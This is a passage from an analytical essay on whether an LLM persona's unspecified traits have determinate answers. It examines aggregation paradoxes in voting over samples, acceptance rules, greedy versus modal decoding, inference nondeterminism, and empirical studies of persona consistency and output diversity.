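Each reply is consistent, but the majority's answers are inconsistent with one another. Legal scholars found the same pattern in courts. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives an example from Kornhauser and Sager in which three judges decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant breached it, and whether the defendant is therefore liable. With those three questions as its column headings, the table would describe this case. The defendant loses if the court votes on the first two questions and draws the conclusion from the results, but wins if it votes directly on liability. List and Pettit call the general problem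 the *discursive dilemma*.

Sampling more replies makes a contradictory description of Nora more likely. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) treats the vote as an estimate of the model's answer distribution, which becomes more reliable as the number of samples increases. Nora's distribution has a majority for a brother, a majority for an accordion and a majority against her having both. Three admissible replies produce the contradiction about 22% of the time, and 101 replies produce it more than 99% of the time. More sampling needn't have this effect for every persona. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, prove that under mild conditions the chance of such a contradiction among *n* voters is zero, shrinks exponentially, shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, or doesn't approach zero. If B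 had a weight of 0.6, for instance, the majority would eventually settle on a brother and no accordion, which is consistent.

List and Pettit also prove that majority voting isn't the only culprit. They consider any procedure that takes each voter's complete, consistent and logically closed set of judgments and returns one set for the group. ("Complete" means that it accepts every statement or its negation, and "closed" that it includes whatever follows from its members.) They place three conditions on the procedure:

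- *Universal domain*: it works for every possible combination of such sets.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which voter holds which set.
- *Systematicity*: the verdict on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

No procedure can satisfy all three conditions and always return a complete, consistent and closed set when there are two or more voters and the questions are at least as rich as "brother?", "accordion?" and "both?".

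"Brother", "accordion" and "not both" each hold in two of the three replies in the table, so by anonymity and systematicity they must all get the same verdict. If the procedure accepts all three, the result is inconsistent. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "both". But "both" implies "brother", which it has rejected.

Anonymity is hard to give up for samples from a model, because they are interchangeable draws. Universal domain is easier to relax when the answers have a natural order. If the questions are whether Nora retired after 50, after 55 and after 60, we can order the replies by the retirement age they imply, and majority voting gives the answers of the median reply. A, B and C have no such order, because each disagrees with the other two on one question.

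Dropping the completeness requirement doesn't stop a fixed threshold from giving inconsistent descriptions. Completeness seems the obvious requirement to drop, because a persona has open traits and a procedure shouldn't have to settle them all. But a fixed threshold already leaves many questions unsettled, and its description of the persona's birthday is still inconsistent.

### What the repairs cost

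Kyburg's solution is to drop the rule that anyone who accepts two statements must also accept their conjunction. He distinguishes accepting a contradiction, such as "Nora had a brother and didn't", from accepting several statements that can't all be true. A threshold rule never accepts a contradiction, because a contradiction has probability 0. It can accept several statements that can't all be true, but he thinks this is tolerable. Scientists can be confident that each of a thousand measurements is accurate to within three standard deviations, and also confident that at least one isn't. *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) describes how this would work in conversation. A speaker would answer with a flat "no" when asked whether one particular ticket will win, but would give only a probability when asked about two tickets together.

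This is a reasonable policy for belief, because a believer can expect to be wrong somewhere. It is much less attractive as an account of what is true. Each of the scientist's measurements may be wrong about a real length, whereas the threshold rule is supposed to determine the facts about Nora. If it is a fact that she had a brother and a fact that she had an accordion, then it is also a fact that she had both. Lewis accepted truths that can't be combined, but only for stories that contradict themselves, and Nora's prompt doesn't.

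We could instead require a probability of 1. The results are then consistent and closed, but for Nora only "brother or accordion" and whatever follows from it pass. The 0.66 and the 0.64 no longer affect what passes. This is the same as the first reading, except where an admissible completion has zero weight.

A third option is to vary the threshold. Kyburg sets it by what is at stake. For someone whose decisions never involve odds longer than 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75 is as good as certainty. But an illustrator sketching Nora's childhood room might accept odds of 3 to 2, a threshold of 0.6, which would bring back the original contradiction. It also seems odd that Nora's childhood should depend on how much a mistake would matter to the illustrator.

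The threshold could also rise with the number of possible answers. If a question has *n* of them, Adams's bound guarantees consistency for any threshold above (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 2/3 for Nora's room and 365/366 for her birthday. But then "Nora's birthday isn't 1 January" is true if the question is whether her birthday is 1 January, and not true if the question is which day it is, even though the statement's weight is 0.997 in both cases.

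Other repairs keep the threshold at 0.6 and check each new statement against those already accepted. The outcome then depends on the order. Accepting "brother" and then "accordion" gives a Nora who had both. Accepting "not both" first gives B if "brother" comes next and C if "accordion" does. Kyburg describes a refinement by Teng that recalculates the probabilities after each acceptance. Once we accept the brother, the accordion's probability falls to 0.45 and that question stays open, which is more sensible. But the order still matters, because if we begin with the accordion, we accept it and leave the brother open. List and Pettit suggest that groups agree on which questions come first. Courts can follow legal doctrine, which puts the contract before liability, but nothing in Nora's prompt sets an order.

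Voting on whole completions avoids contradictions, because every candidate is consistent. *Structured Self-Consistency* (2026) does this for formatted output such as instructions to a household robot. The program discards invalid outputs, groups the rest by meaning and keeps the largest group. *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) covers a harder case, in which a model draws flowcharts and every sample may be partly wrong. Voting on each box separately can keep a box that breaks the rules for flowcharts, such as a second starting point. So the method records how often each element appears, then searches for the best chart that obeys all the rules.

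For Nora, the whole-completion vote picks B, with 0.36 of the weight, though nearly two thirds of the replies differ from it. A search like Chen and colleagues' could pick a different completion. Suppose we score each completion by adding the weights of its answers. If we score only "brother?" and "accordion?", A wins with 0.66 + 0.64 = 1.30, though it is the least common of the three. If we also score "both?", B wins with 1.72 to A's 1.60.

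### Leitgeb's stability theory

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb proposed a rule that uses probabilities to decide which statements to accept, while keeping those statements consistent and accepting their conjunctions. As *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) explains, a hypothesis is *stable* if its probability stays above a threshold of at least one half given any new evidence that doesn't rule it out. The rule accepts only the strongest stable hypothesis and everything that follows from it. The accepted statements can't conflict, because they all follow from the same hypothesis.

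With the threshold at one half, there is an easy test of whether a hypothesis stays above it under any compatible evidence. A hypothesis can be treated as a set of completions. The most damaging compatible evidence rules out every completion in the set except the least probable one, and none outside the set. The hypothesis passes if that remaining completion is more probable than all the completions outside the set combined.

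| Hypothesis | Least probable member | Weight outside | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 0.36 | 0.64 | no |
| A or B (a brother) | 0.30 | 0.34 | no |
| A or C (an accordion) | 0.30 | 0.36 | no |
| B or C (exactly one) | 0.34 | 0.30 | yes |
| A, B or C | 0.30 | 0 | yes |

A alone and C alone fall further short of stability than B does, so the strongest stable hypothesis is "B or C". Under the rule, we accept that Nora had exactly one of the two traits but leave open which one, which removes the contradiction.

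The rule counts it as false that Nora had both a brother and an accordion, although the prompt explicitly allows this and 30% of the admissible replies say she did. Suppose she then mentions the accordion. The rule still accepts "exactly one", as the theory guarantees, so it now implies that she had no brother, even though the weight of "no brother" is then only 0.53. If she had mentioned the brother first, the rule would have implied, with similarly weak support, that she had no accordion.

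C also has to outweigh A, and it leads only narrowly in the researchers' 960 replies, by 326 to 288, which could be chance. They would need about 1,500 replies for a gap of 0.04 to exceed the usual 95% margin of error. If we set the threshold for stability at 0.6 instead of one half, "B or C" fails, because its probability after the accordion would be only 0.53.

A bigger difficulty is that stability depends on how we divide the possibilities. Suppose the researchers again distinguish piano accordions from button accordions, and each kind gets half the weight. C splits into two completions of 0.17, and A into two of 0.15. "Exactly one" still has a total weight of 0.70, but it is no longer stable, because its least probable member is now 0.17 and the completions outside it total 0.30. Only the set of all the completions is stable. So whether it is true that Nora didn't have both depends on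 whether the researchers distinguish the two kinds of accordion.

Dividing the possibilities more coarsely does not remove the contradiction. If the only distinction is between having a brother and not having one, the weights are 0.66 and 0.34, and "brother" is stable. If the only distinction is about the accordion, "accordion" is stable. If the only distinction is whether both are true, "not both" is stable. Each result is consistent by itself, but the three together produce the same contradiction as the threshold of 0.6.

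A defender of the threshold can say that some dependence on the question is unavoidable. Lin and Kelly (2012), in *A geo-logical solution to the lottery paradox, with applications to conditional logic*, prove theorems against the requirement that what we accept should not depend on the question we are asking. This dependence may be tolerable for belief, since people form beliefs to answer particular questions, but it is harder to accept that Nora's past changes with the question.

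With finer divisions, the rule also accepts less. Flaminio and colleagues prove that if the strongest accepted hypothesis contains *n* possibilities, its weight must be more than *n*/(*n* + 1). A pair needs more than 2/3, so "B or C" just passes with 0.70, and a set of 99 needs more than 0.99. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) objects that stability puts implausible constraints on what someone can believe at a given time, and *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* argues that Leitgeb's theory may be too sceptical for real life. This problem especially affects personas, because every reply leaves something open and we can always split a completion further. Once the pieces are small enough, any weight outside a set makes it unstable, so the rule accepts only what holds in every completion that has any weight.

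## Taking the single most probable answer as the persona's own

Voting on whole completions gave B, a Nora with a brother and no accordion. A simpler proposal does without the voting. Set the temperature to 0, ask Nora to describe herself, and treat what she says as the truth about her. (The temperature formula divides by *T*, so programs usually treat a setting of 0 as a request for greedy decoding.)

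The proposal has the advantage of giving one story, which is usually coherent because the program picks each token based on the tokens before it. Anyone who starts from the same prompt should also get the same story, and nobody has to justify a threshold like 0.6.

But B denies the accordion that Nora has in 64% of completions by weight, and greedy decoding doesn't always arrive at B.

### Brother first or accordion first

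Most open traits won't come up in a self-description, however long it is, so users have to ask about them. Suppose they ask about the brother and the accordion separately, at temperature 0, and Nora's answers follow the weights in her table:

| Order of questions | First answer | Second answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brother, then accordion | yes (0.66) | no (0.36/0.66 = 0.55) | B |
| Accordion, then brother | yes (0.64) | no (0.34/0.64 = 0.53) | C |

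Nora has whichever trait the user asks about first, and not the other. Each conversation is consistent, which is an improvement on trait-by-trait majority voting. But Nora's answers about both traits differ between the two conversations, even though neither involved any randomness. If a user opens a new conversation for each question, Nora says yes both times.

A defender could name one official question, such as "Who or what was in your room?" The order of the questions would then no longer matter, but the order of the words still would.

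### Three most probable Noras

Imagine that Nora has only seven possible replies to that question, with these probabilities:

| Reply | Probability | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| "Only an accordion." | 0.20 | C |
| "My brother." | 0.18 | B |
| "Just my brother." | 0.18 | B |
| "An accordion." | 0.14 | C |
| "My brother and an accordion." | 0.12 | A |
| "My brother and my accordion." | 0.10 | A |
| "An accordion and my brother." | 0.08 | A |

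The totals for A, B and C are still 0.30, 0.36 and 0.34. Treat each word and each full stop as one token.

*Greedy decoding* starts with "My", since the three replies that begin that way have a total probability of 0.40. "Brother" comes next in all three. Then "and" is more probable than the full stop (0.22 to 0.18), and "an" is more probable than "my" (0.12 to 0.10). The result is A, "My brother and an accordion".

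The *modal answer*, meaning the complete reply with the highest probability, is "Only an accordion", which is C.

The *most common meaning* is B, because its two wordings add up to 0.36.

So one distribution gives three different Noras, and each could be called the most probable. It is well known that greedy decoding may not produce the modal answer. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical introduction to the subject, notes that picking the most likely next token can miss a more probable sequence that begins with a less likely token.

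Lowering the temperature gradually doesn't lead to the modal answer either. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that low-temperature sampling favours the most probable complete texts. To compare first words, an ordinary sampler adds up the probabilities of all the replies that start with each word, then raises each total to the power 1/*T*. To favour probable complete replies, it would have to raise each reply's probability to that power before adding. At *T* = 0.25 the power is 4. An ordinary sampler compares 0.40⁴ for "My" with 0.20⁴ for "Only", so it strongly favours "My". Sharpening whole replies compares 0.18⁴ + 0.12⁴ + 0.10⁴ (about 0.0014) for "My" with 0.20⁴ (0.0016) for "Only", so it favours "Only".

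The most probable answer and the most common meaning can differ in real models too. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, sharpened the probabilities of whole chains of reasoning with the same power of 4, then took a vote on the final answers. In seven of nine combinations of model and test, the vote did worse than it had without sharpening, by up to 18.5 percentage points. They explain that several moderately probable chains may lead to the right answer while the single most probable chain leads to a wrong one, which sharpening then favours. They could check the answers to their problems, but nobody can check whether C is a worse answer than B about Nora.

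### When the most probable reply is empty

Machine translation researchers found problems with using the most probable answer some years ago. Finding it usually takes too much computation, so programs approximate it. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found a model's exact most probable German translation for each of 2,169 English sentences. Every extra token lowers a text's probability, so their search could abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

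For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable of all possible German translations was an empty one. Greedy decoding failed to find the most probable translation for 73.6% of the sentences, which improved the output, because its translations were decent and the most probable ones were mostly useless.

In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) put much of the blame on searching for the mode, the single most probable translation, whereas Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model. They drew 1,000 samples for each sentence and found that the samples matched human translations fairly well in length and vocabulary. When a sentence's samples included any empty translations, they included only about one on average. The probability was spread over so many translations that Eikema and Aziz considered the most probable one "essentially arbitrary".

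This doesn't happen on every task. Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, studied models that produce inflected forms of words, such as "ran" from "run". The empty string was almost never the mode, and greedy decoding often found the mode. That makes sense, because a word usually has one correct past tense but a sentence has many good translations. A yes-or-no question about Nora's accordion is more like the past tense, while a request for her life story is more like the translation, with even more good answers.

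These were small, specialised models. The largest general-purpose models I'd expect to behave better, but exact searches on them are scarce.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel report one of the few exact results for general-purpose models in *MAP's not dead yet* (2023). They searched for the most probable reply to each prompt in three versions of LLaMA-7B, an open model that is tiny by current standards. That reply was empty for 70.7% of prompts in the version that only continued text, and for 16% and 7.7% in two versions trained to follow instructions. In those two, the empty replies were mostly to open-ended questions.

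Yoshida and colleagues also show why better training may not fix this. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and the training data occasionally replaces a good abstract with one of ten bad ones. If this happens more often than about 8 times in 10³⁰, each bad abstract is more probable than any particular good one. A perfectly trained model's most probable abstract would then be a bad one, even though the model would almost never produce a bad one when sampled.

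The same would happen with Nora's life story. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally probable ways for her to tell it, and one reply in a trillion is exactly "Mind your own business", then that refusal is her single most probable answer.

We could discard refusals, as the researchers did with their piles, and look for the most probable answer among the rest. Yoshida and colleagues similarly searched for the most probable text of a given length. The results from a translation model and a story model were nearly always fluent when the length was sufficient. But someone has to choose the length, and the most probable short account of Nora's life may not agree with the most probable long one.

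The most probable answer can be unrepresentative of the persona even when it is fluent. If Nora has 100 independent traits, each with a 0.9 probability of taking its ordinary value, a typical sampled Nora has about ten unusual traits. The most probable Nora has none, which makes her extremely unusual, with a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a general feature of distributions with many dimensions, and reports that conversational systems have largely abandoned beam search, a method that tracks several probable partial texts to get closer to the most probable full text.

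Greedy decoding can cause models that reason before they reply to loop. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to several open reasoning models, and all of them sometimes got stuck repeating the same text at low temperatures. With greedy decoding, one small model looped in 30% of its responses, while the larger model it was distilled from looped in only 4%. Harder problems usually caused more looping, and several ordinary chat models showed little of it, so a question about a childhood bedroom probably wouldn't trigger it. Still, most providers of reasoning models recommend a temperature above 0, so it would be odd to treat the answer at 0 as the persona's own.

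### Other people's requests

Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same reply twice. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers sent a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

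The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. In one example from Thinking Machines, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears when the computer rounds the first result. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware groups its additions. The same batch gives the same result every time, but a user can't control which other requests are in it. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one is most probable, and the rest of the reply can change with it.

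Feynman's birthplace stayed the same when the wording changed, because Queens is in New York City. Nora's details are invented, so nothing keeps them the same when the wording changes. The gap between 0.55 and 0.45 is probably too wide for rounding to reverse, but a long life story contains many choices with smaller gaps, so whether Nora had a dog could depend on how many other people were using the server at the time.

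Engineers can fix this by making the order of addition independent of the batch. When Thinking Machines did so, all 1,000 replies were identical, though in a separate speed test an early version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. Later systems have reduced the cost:

- *LLM-42* (2026) enforces repeatable output only for the requests that need it.
- Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that changing only the load on a standard server changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Their fix takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings.
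- Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the repeatable modes that two popular server programs now include. With one small model, every configuration still produced some mismatched scores. Their own system passed all 5,488 comparisons.

A mismatch in the scores doesn't always change the text. But even a perfect fix guarantees repetition only for one model on one fixed setup. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or version of the graphics processors can also change the responses. Anyone who takes the most probable answer as Nora's own would therefore also have to specify the hardware that produces it.

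Some services don't offer temperature 0. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* warns that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer quotes an error message saying that a GPT-5 model accepts only a temperature of 1.

Repeatability is also weak evidence that an answer is the persona's own. A fixed random seed makes an ordinary sample repeatable too, but that is no reason to treat the sample as the real Nora's answer.

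### Looking for a central answer

Eikema and Aziz instead recommend *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, which picks the candidate that agrees best, on average, with the model's other possible outputs. A utility function *u*(*y*, *h*) measures how well a candidate *h* would do if *y* were the right answer, and the best candidate has the highest expected utility when *y* is drawn from the model's own distribution. In practice, a program draws some samples, compares each with all the others, and keeps the one with the highest average score.

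With 30 samples per sentence and a standard measure of translation quality as the utility, this method did better than beam search for most of the language pairs with little training data, but somewhat worse for English and German. It also gives empty translations a very low score, because they resemble none of the other samples. Counting can't single out an empty translation if all 1,000 samples are different. A stray "As an AI, I never had a childhood" would also score low because it would differ from the other answers.

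For Nora, the result depends on what we count as agreement:

| Utility | Winner | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if the wording is identical, otherwise 0 | C ("Only an accordion.") | 0.20 |
| 1 if the completion is the same, otherwise 0 | B | 0.36 |
| 1 point each for agreeing about the brother and the accordion | A | 1.30 |

The top row is the modal answer again. Eikema and Aziz point out that searching for the mode is minimum Bayes risk decoding with a utility that gives no credit for a near miss. The bottom row is the answer-by-answer scoring from the discussion of voting. A wins again because it is never completely wrong, whereas B and C differ on both traits.

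This is a sensible way to choose a translation, because a translation can be nearly right and people have some idea of what makes one better. It's harder to say what it would mean to be nearly right about Nora. If 40% of her replies have her retire at 60, 25% at 62 and 35% at 65, then a utility that penalises each year of error equally selects 62, the least common answer. That is the best guess for someone who wants to be off by as few years as possible, but it doesn't seem to show when she retired.

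### Whether the rule is only a convention

Always choosing the *second* most probable completion would also give one consistent Nora, namely C, with no threshold and no randomness. So these advantages don't explain why the most probable answer should be the true one. Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities similarly points out that the programs that select tokens could just as well always take the third most probable word. He thinks the choice of sampling method is "more about us and our interests" than about the model. In his example, a model trained mostly on libertarian texts and partly on socialist ones gives "taxation is theft" a higher probability than "taxation is just". To predict its training data well, the model must give some probability to both continuations, and it can do so without having to adopt either view.

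The top completion, B, is the best guess for anyone who has to predict a single completion, but that guess will be wrong 64% of the time.

A defender of the rule can accept that it is a convention and reply that facts about fictional characters also depend on conventions. Readers treat Conan Doyle's own stories as the Sherlock Holmes canon and leave out the thousands of imitations. Logic doesn't require this choice, but it still makes sense to say that Holmes lived in Baker Street. If people can agree that an author's word settles facts about a character, they can presumably agree that greedy decoding settles facts about a persona.

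People can adopt the convention that a persona's most probable answer is its own, but so far they haven't. The Holmes canon works because readers and publishers follow it. Most people who talk to personas have never heard of greedy decoding, and they take the replies they get at ordinary temperatures at face value. If Nora had just described her accordion to a user, the user would be surprised to learn that the description was false because it conflicted with a more probable reply that nobody had generated.

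Suppose Nora's operator adopted the rule, ran the model once at temperature 0, and published the result as her official biography. Publishing it could well settle what is true of Nora, but publishing a biography chosen by tossing a coin would settle it equally well. The probabilities would explain only why the operator picked this biography, as a novelist's reasons explain why she chose a plot.

The operator would also have to put the biography in the prompt, or Nora would keep contradicting it. Once it's there, it settles her traits, and all three readings should agree about them.

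Which biography to publish is then a practical question. If many users have already talked to Nora and the operator wants as many of them as possible to find no contradiction, B is the best choice because it matches 36% of the earlier conversations. A is better if the operator wants to contradict as few details as possible, since it contradicts an average of 0.70 details per conversation, compared with 0.98 for B.

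## How much personas vary when the same question is asked again

Nora's weights are fictional, so they can't show whether real personas vary as much as she does. Researchers have measured this variation in real models by asking the same questions again. Asking again can mean drawing a new sample from exactly the same context, changing the wording or order of the questions, or changing the preceding conversation.

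Variation from sampling and variation from wording are easy to confuse because they can produce the same totals. Suppose researchers ask Nora about the accordion in many different wordings, and 64% of her answers are yes. Every wording might get a yes 64% of the time. Or she might always say yes to 64% of the wordings and always say no to the rest, in which case resampling any one of them would show no variation. The total is also 64% in a mixed case where half the wordings get a yes 90% of the time and the other half 38%. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.23 when *p* is 0.64. In the mixed case, 0.16 of that would come from sampling and 0.07 from wording.

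### Shuffled questionnaires

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) gave two personality questionnaires to 25 open models with up to 685 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). They collected over two million responses in this test, PERSIST. The questionnaires contain 71 statements, such as "Is talkative", and the model rates how well each statement applies to it from 1 to 5. The researchers put the statements in 250 orders and, in another test, reworded each one in 100 ways.

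Most of these tests ran at temperature 0, so the spread came almost entirely from changes to the context. Order and history are hard to separate because the model's earlier ratings stayed in the context, and shuffling the statements also changed the history before each one. Shuffling has an effect only when that history is in the context.

Larger models gave steadier answers, but standard deviations were still above 0.3 points in models with more than 400 billion parameters, of which only Llama 3.1 405B was in the temperature-0 tests. A model that answers 4 in nine out of ten orders and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. Variation of this size means the persona doesn't always give the same rating, but it wouldn't make a talkative persona quiet. The paper suggests that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour. That seems too strong a conclusion from shifts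 of this size, though a few statements could shift much more than the average.

Rewording the statements increased the spread further in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but had no significant effect in the 19 smaller ones. Keeping earlier answers in the conversation, instead of asking each question in a new one, made the four large models more consistent and the small ones much less consistent. Perhaps only the large models can use their earlier answers as evidence about the character they are playing.

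Given detailed persona instructions, a Buddhist monk persona varied less than the default assistant, and a persona with symptoms of schizophrenia varied more. Some of the extra variation may be in character rather than a failure to play the part.

Reasoning before answering increased the spread. This test ran at temperature 0.6 and included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, the only Claude models in the study. Reasoning also led most of the GPT-OSS and Qwen 3 models to assign a higher probability to whatever rating they gave. The randomness had shifted from the choice of rating to the reasoning before it. Estimating a persona's weights from the final answer's probability would therefore overstate how settled the answer is.

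A long conversation can change a persona's behaviour while barely changing its self-description. In *Stable Personas* (2026), personas' average self-ratings rose by at most 0.20 points between turn 6 and turn 18, but observers' ratings of the most pronounced personas fell by 2.7 to 4 points, depending on the prompt format. Differences between conversations accounted for about 5.5% of the variance.

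### Birth years and children

*PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) asked personas for facts about themselves, including their birth year, job and number of children. These questions are more like whether Nora had an accordion than like personality ratings, which are a matter of degree. The study tested eight groups of ten personas: five groups ran on Gemini 3 Flash, two used models fine-tuned for role-play, and one came from the commercial service Character.ai.

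Each persona answered ten questions, then answered them again in a new conversation. At temperature 1, with the questions in the same order, the answers matched 79% to 92% of the time for the Gemini groups, 55% for Character.ai, and 59% and 31% for the two fine-tuned groups. With greedy decoding and a shuffled order, the Gemini rates rose slightly, to between 83% and 95%, but the fine-tuned rates fell to 40% and 15%. Removing sampling noise therefore doesn't guarantee that a persona's biography stays the same.

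These figures don't show how much open traits vary, because many of the personas' descriptions included an age or a job. Some mismatches are probably failures to follow the description, and the fine-tuned models often gave irrelevant answers. Even the temperature-1 test isn't pure resampling, because only the first question has the same context both times. Each later question follows the persona's own earlier answers.

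Within a single conversation, most groups repeated their earlier answers about as reliably as the 63 people who took the same test, or more so. We would expect this if the first answer settles the trait for that conversation. The exceptions included a birth year that changed from 1999 to 1944.

### Traits the prompt doesn't assign

Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, looked directly at traits that a description leaves out. They gave models personas defined by happiness, occupation, personality or political stance, then had them fill in surveys, write essays and posts, and chat. For the surveys they used the standard scoring rules, and for everything else GPT-4o judged which traits each response expressed. They measured the spread with entropy, scaled so that an even spread of labels gives 1. For Llama 3.3 70B the averages were:

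| Trait measured | Prompt assigns it | Prompt assigns something else |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.07 | 0.05–0.30 |
| Personality | 0.27 | 0.16–0.26 |
| Occupation | 0.23 | 0.49–0.62 |
| Political stance | 0.40 | 0.71–0.79 |

A 76–24 split between two labels has an entropy of about 0.79. Nora's accordion, at 64–36, would get 0.94.

The measured variation in occupation and political stance is large when the prompt doesn't mention them, partly because the researchers counted neutral responses as random. A persona that never talks about politics is therefore scored like one whose stance keeps changing. Each figure also pools results across five runs and several tasks and prompts, so it doesn't show how much of the variation comes from resampling alone.

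Personality was about as consistent when the prompt didn't assign it as when it did. Models seem to have default personalities, and it can be hard to get them to play someone different. Qwen 2.5 32B, for example, had trouble being consistently antagonistic or careless. The other models were Ministral 8B and two smaller Llamas, and newer models have replaced all five. *PICon* includes a more recent model but covers biography, so it doesn't update these results.

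### Saying yes to everything

A persona can also give the same answer every time for reasons unrelated to the trait. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, compared 56 models with 20,993 people on a 300-item questionnaire. Some items describe a trait and others its opposite, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". A worrier should rate the first high and the second low, but a respondent with a bias towards high numbers will rate both high.

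On a five-point scale, half the difference between the average ratings for the two kinds of item measures how far the trait is from neutral. Half their sum, minus 3, gives the response bias. A model that always answers 4 to both kinds therefore has a neutral trait and a bias of +1, and sampling it again would give the same answers. Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people. It was weaker in the ten proprietary models but still present.

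We could check Nora for the same problem by asking "Did you have an accordion?" and "Was your room free of accordions?" If 95% of her answers to each question were yes, both answers would look nearly settled, but they would contradict each other.

Some differences between models do survive this kind of check. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open-weight models, including Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b, rate over 100,000 words on scales such as how pleasant, moral or masculine each one is. With five samples per word at temperature 1, they collected 74.9 million ratings and split each one into parts:

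rating = overall average + word + model + (model × word) + residual

The "word" part is the variation in ratings that the models share, and it accounted for 32.1% of the variance on average. The "model × word" part is idiosyncrasy, such as one model rating "harbour" as unusually exciting (an invented example), and it accounted for 16.9%. The "model" part is response bias, a tendency to rate everything high or low, and the residual is the variation between samples of the same rating. Together, bias and the residual made up the remaining 51%.

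Idiosyncrasy is the best candidate here for a stable trait. It ranged from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34% for gender associations. A model's quirks on one scale were also easier to predict from its own quirks on the other scales than from those of other models. But the models rated words without playing a character, so we don't know whether these results carry over to Nora. The study included no proprietary models.

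For all ten models, the stochastic ratings, averaged over samples, also matched human ratings better than the temperature-0 ratings did. This is a further reason not to treat the temperature-0 answer as the most authentic.

Choices may reveal more about a model's preferences than ratings do. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the ones they chose. The study found stable preferences, such as an aversion to tedious work, which were stronger and more coherent in more capable models.

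### Elias the lighthouse keeper

Of the cases measured, invented stories come closest to an open trait, because the prompt barely constrains them. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo model, using prompts like "Write a story." A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of them and the name Elias in 26.5%.

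Character names are still fairly varied. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested 20 models in four languages. With ordinary prompts, two randomly chosen characters had the same name 7.3% of the time on average, about as often as if the names were drawn at random from 14 equally common ones. Turning on reasoning made no difference, and banning the most common names mostly made other names common instead.

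Similarity scores can exaggerate how much answers agree. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests and scored how close the replies were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. A model's replies to the same request averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases. But in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20–32% of reply pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8, just because they answered the same prompt. Pairs of the original replies scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

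Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 more recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. When they asked for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the replies used a river, and the rest used a range of rarer images, including sculptors, pickpockets and glaciers. Changing the prompt made the replies more diverse.

### How training narrows the answers

Much of this agreement comes from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers publish each stage of its training. They sampled 16 replies to each prompt and measured how much the meanings differed. Averaged over 15 tasks, the two versions that went through every stage of post-training kept 38% and 34% of the original model's diversity. Versions post-trained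 only with reinforcement learning, without first training on example replies or on pairs of better and worse replies, kept 93%.

Post-trained models often used a more varied vocabulary to say the same thing, so counting different wordings would miss the loss of diversity. Suppressing the model's reasoning didn't restore it. On tasks with checkable answers, some of the lost diversity was wrong answers, and losing those did no harm. But A, B and C are all legitimate answers about Nora, so narrowing them would remove good answers.

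That study covers only one small model. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) finds that larger post-trained models are less diverse than smaller ones, so bigger assistants' answers may vary even less. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) shows that models can also be more diverse than their target data, depending on the model and dataset.

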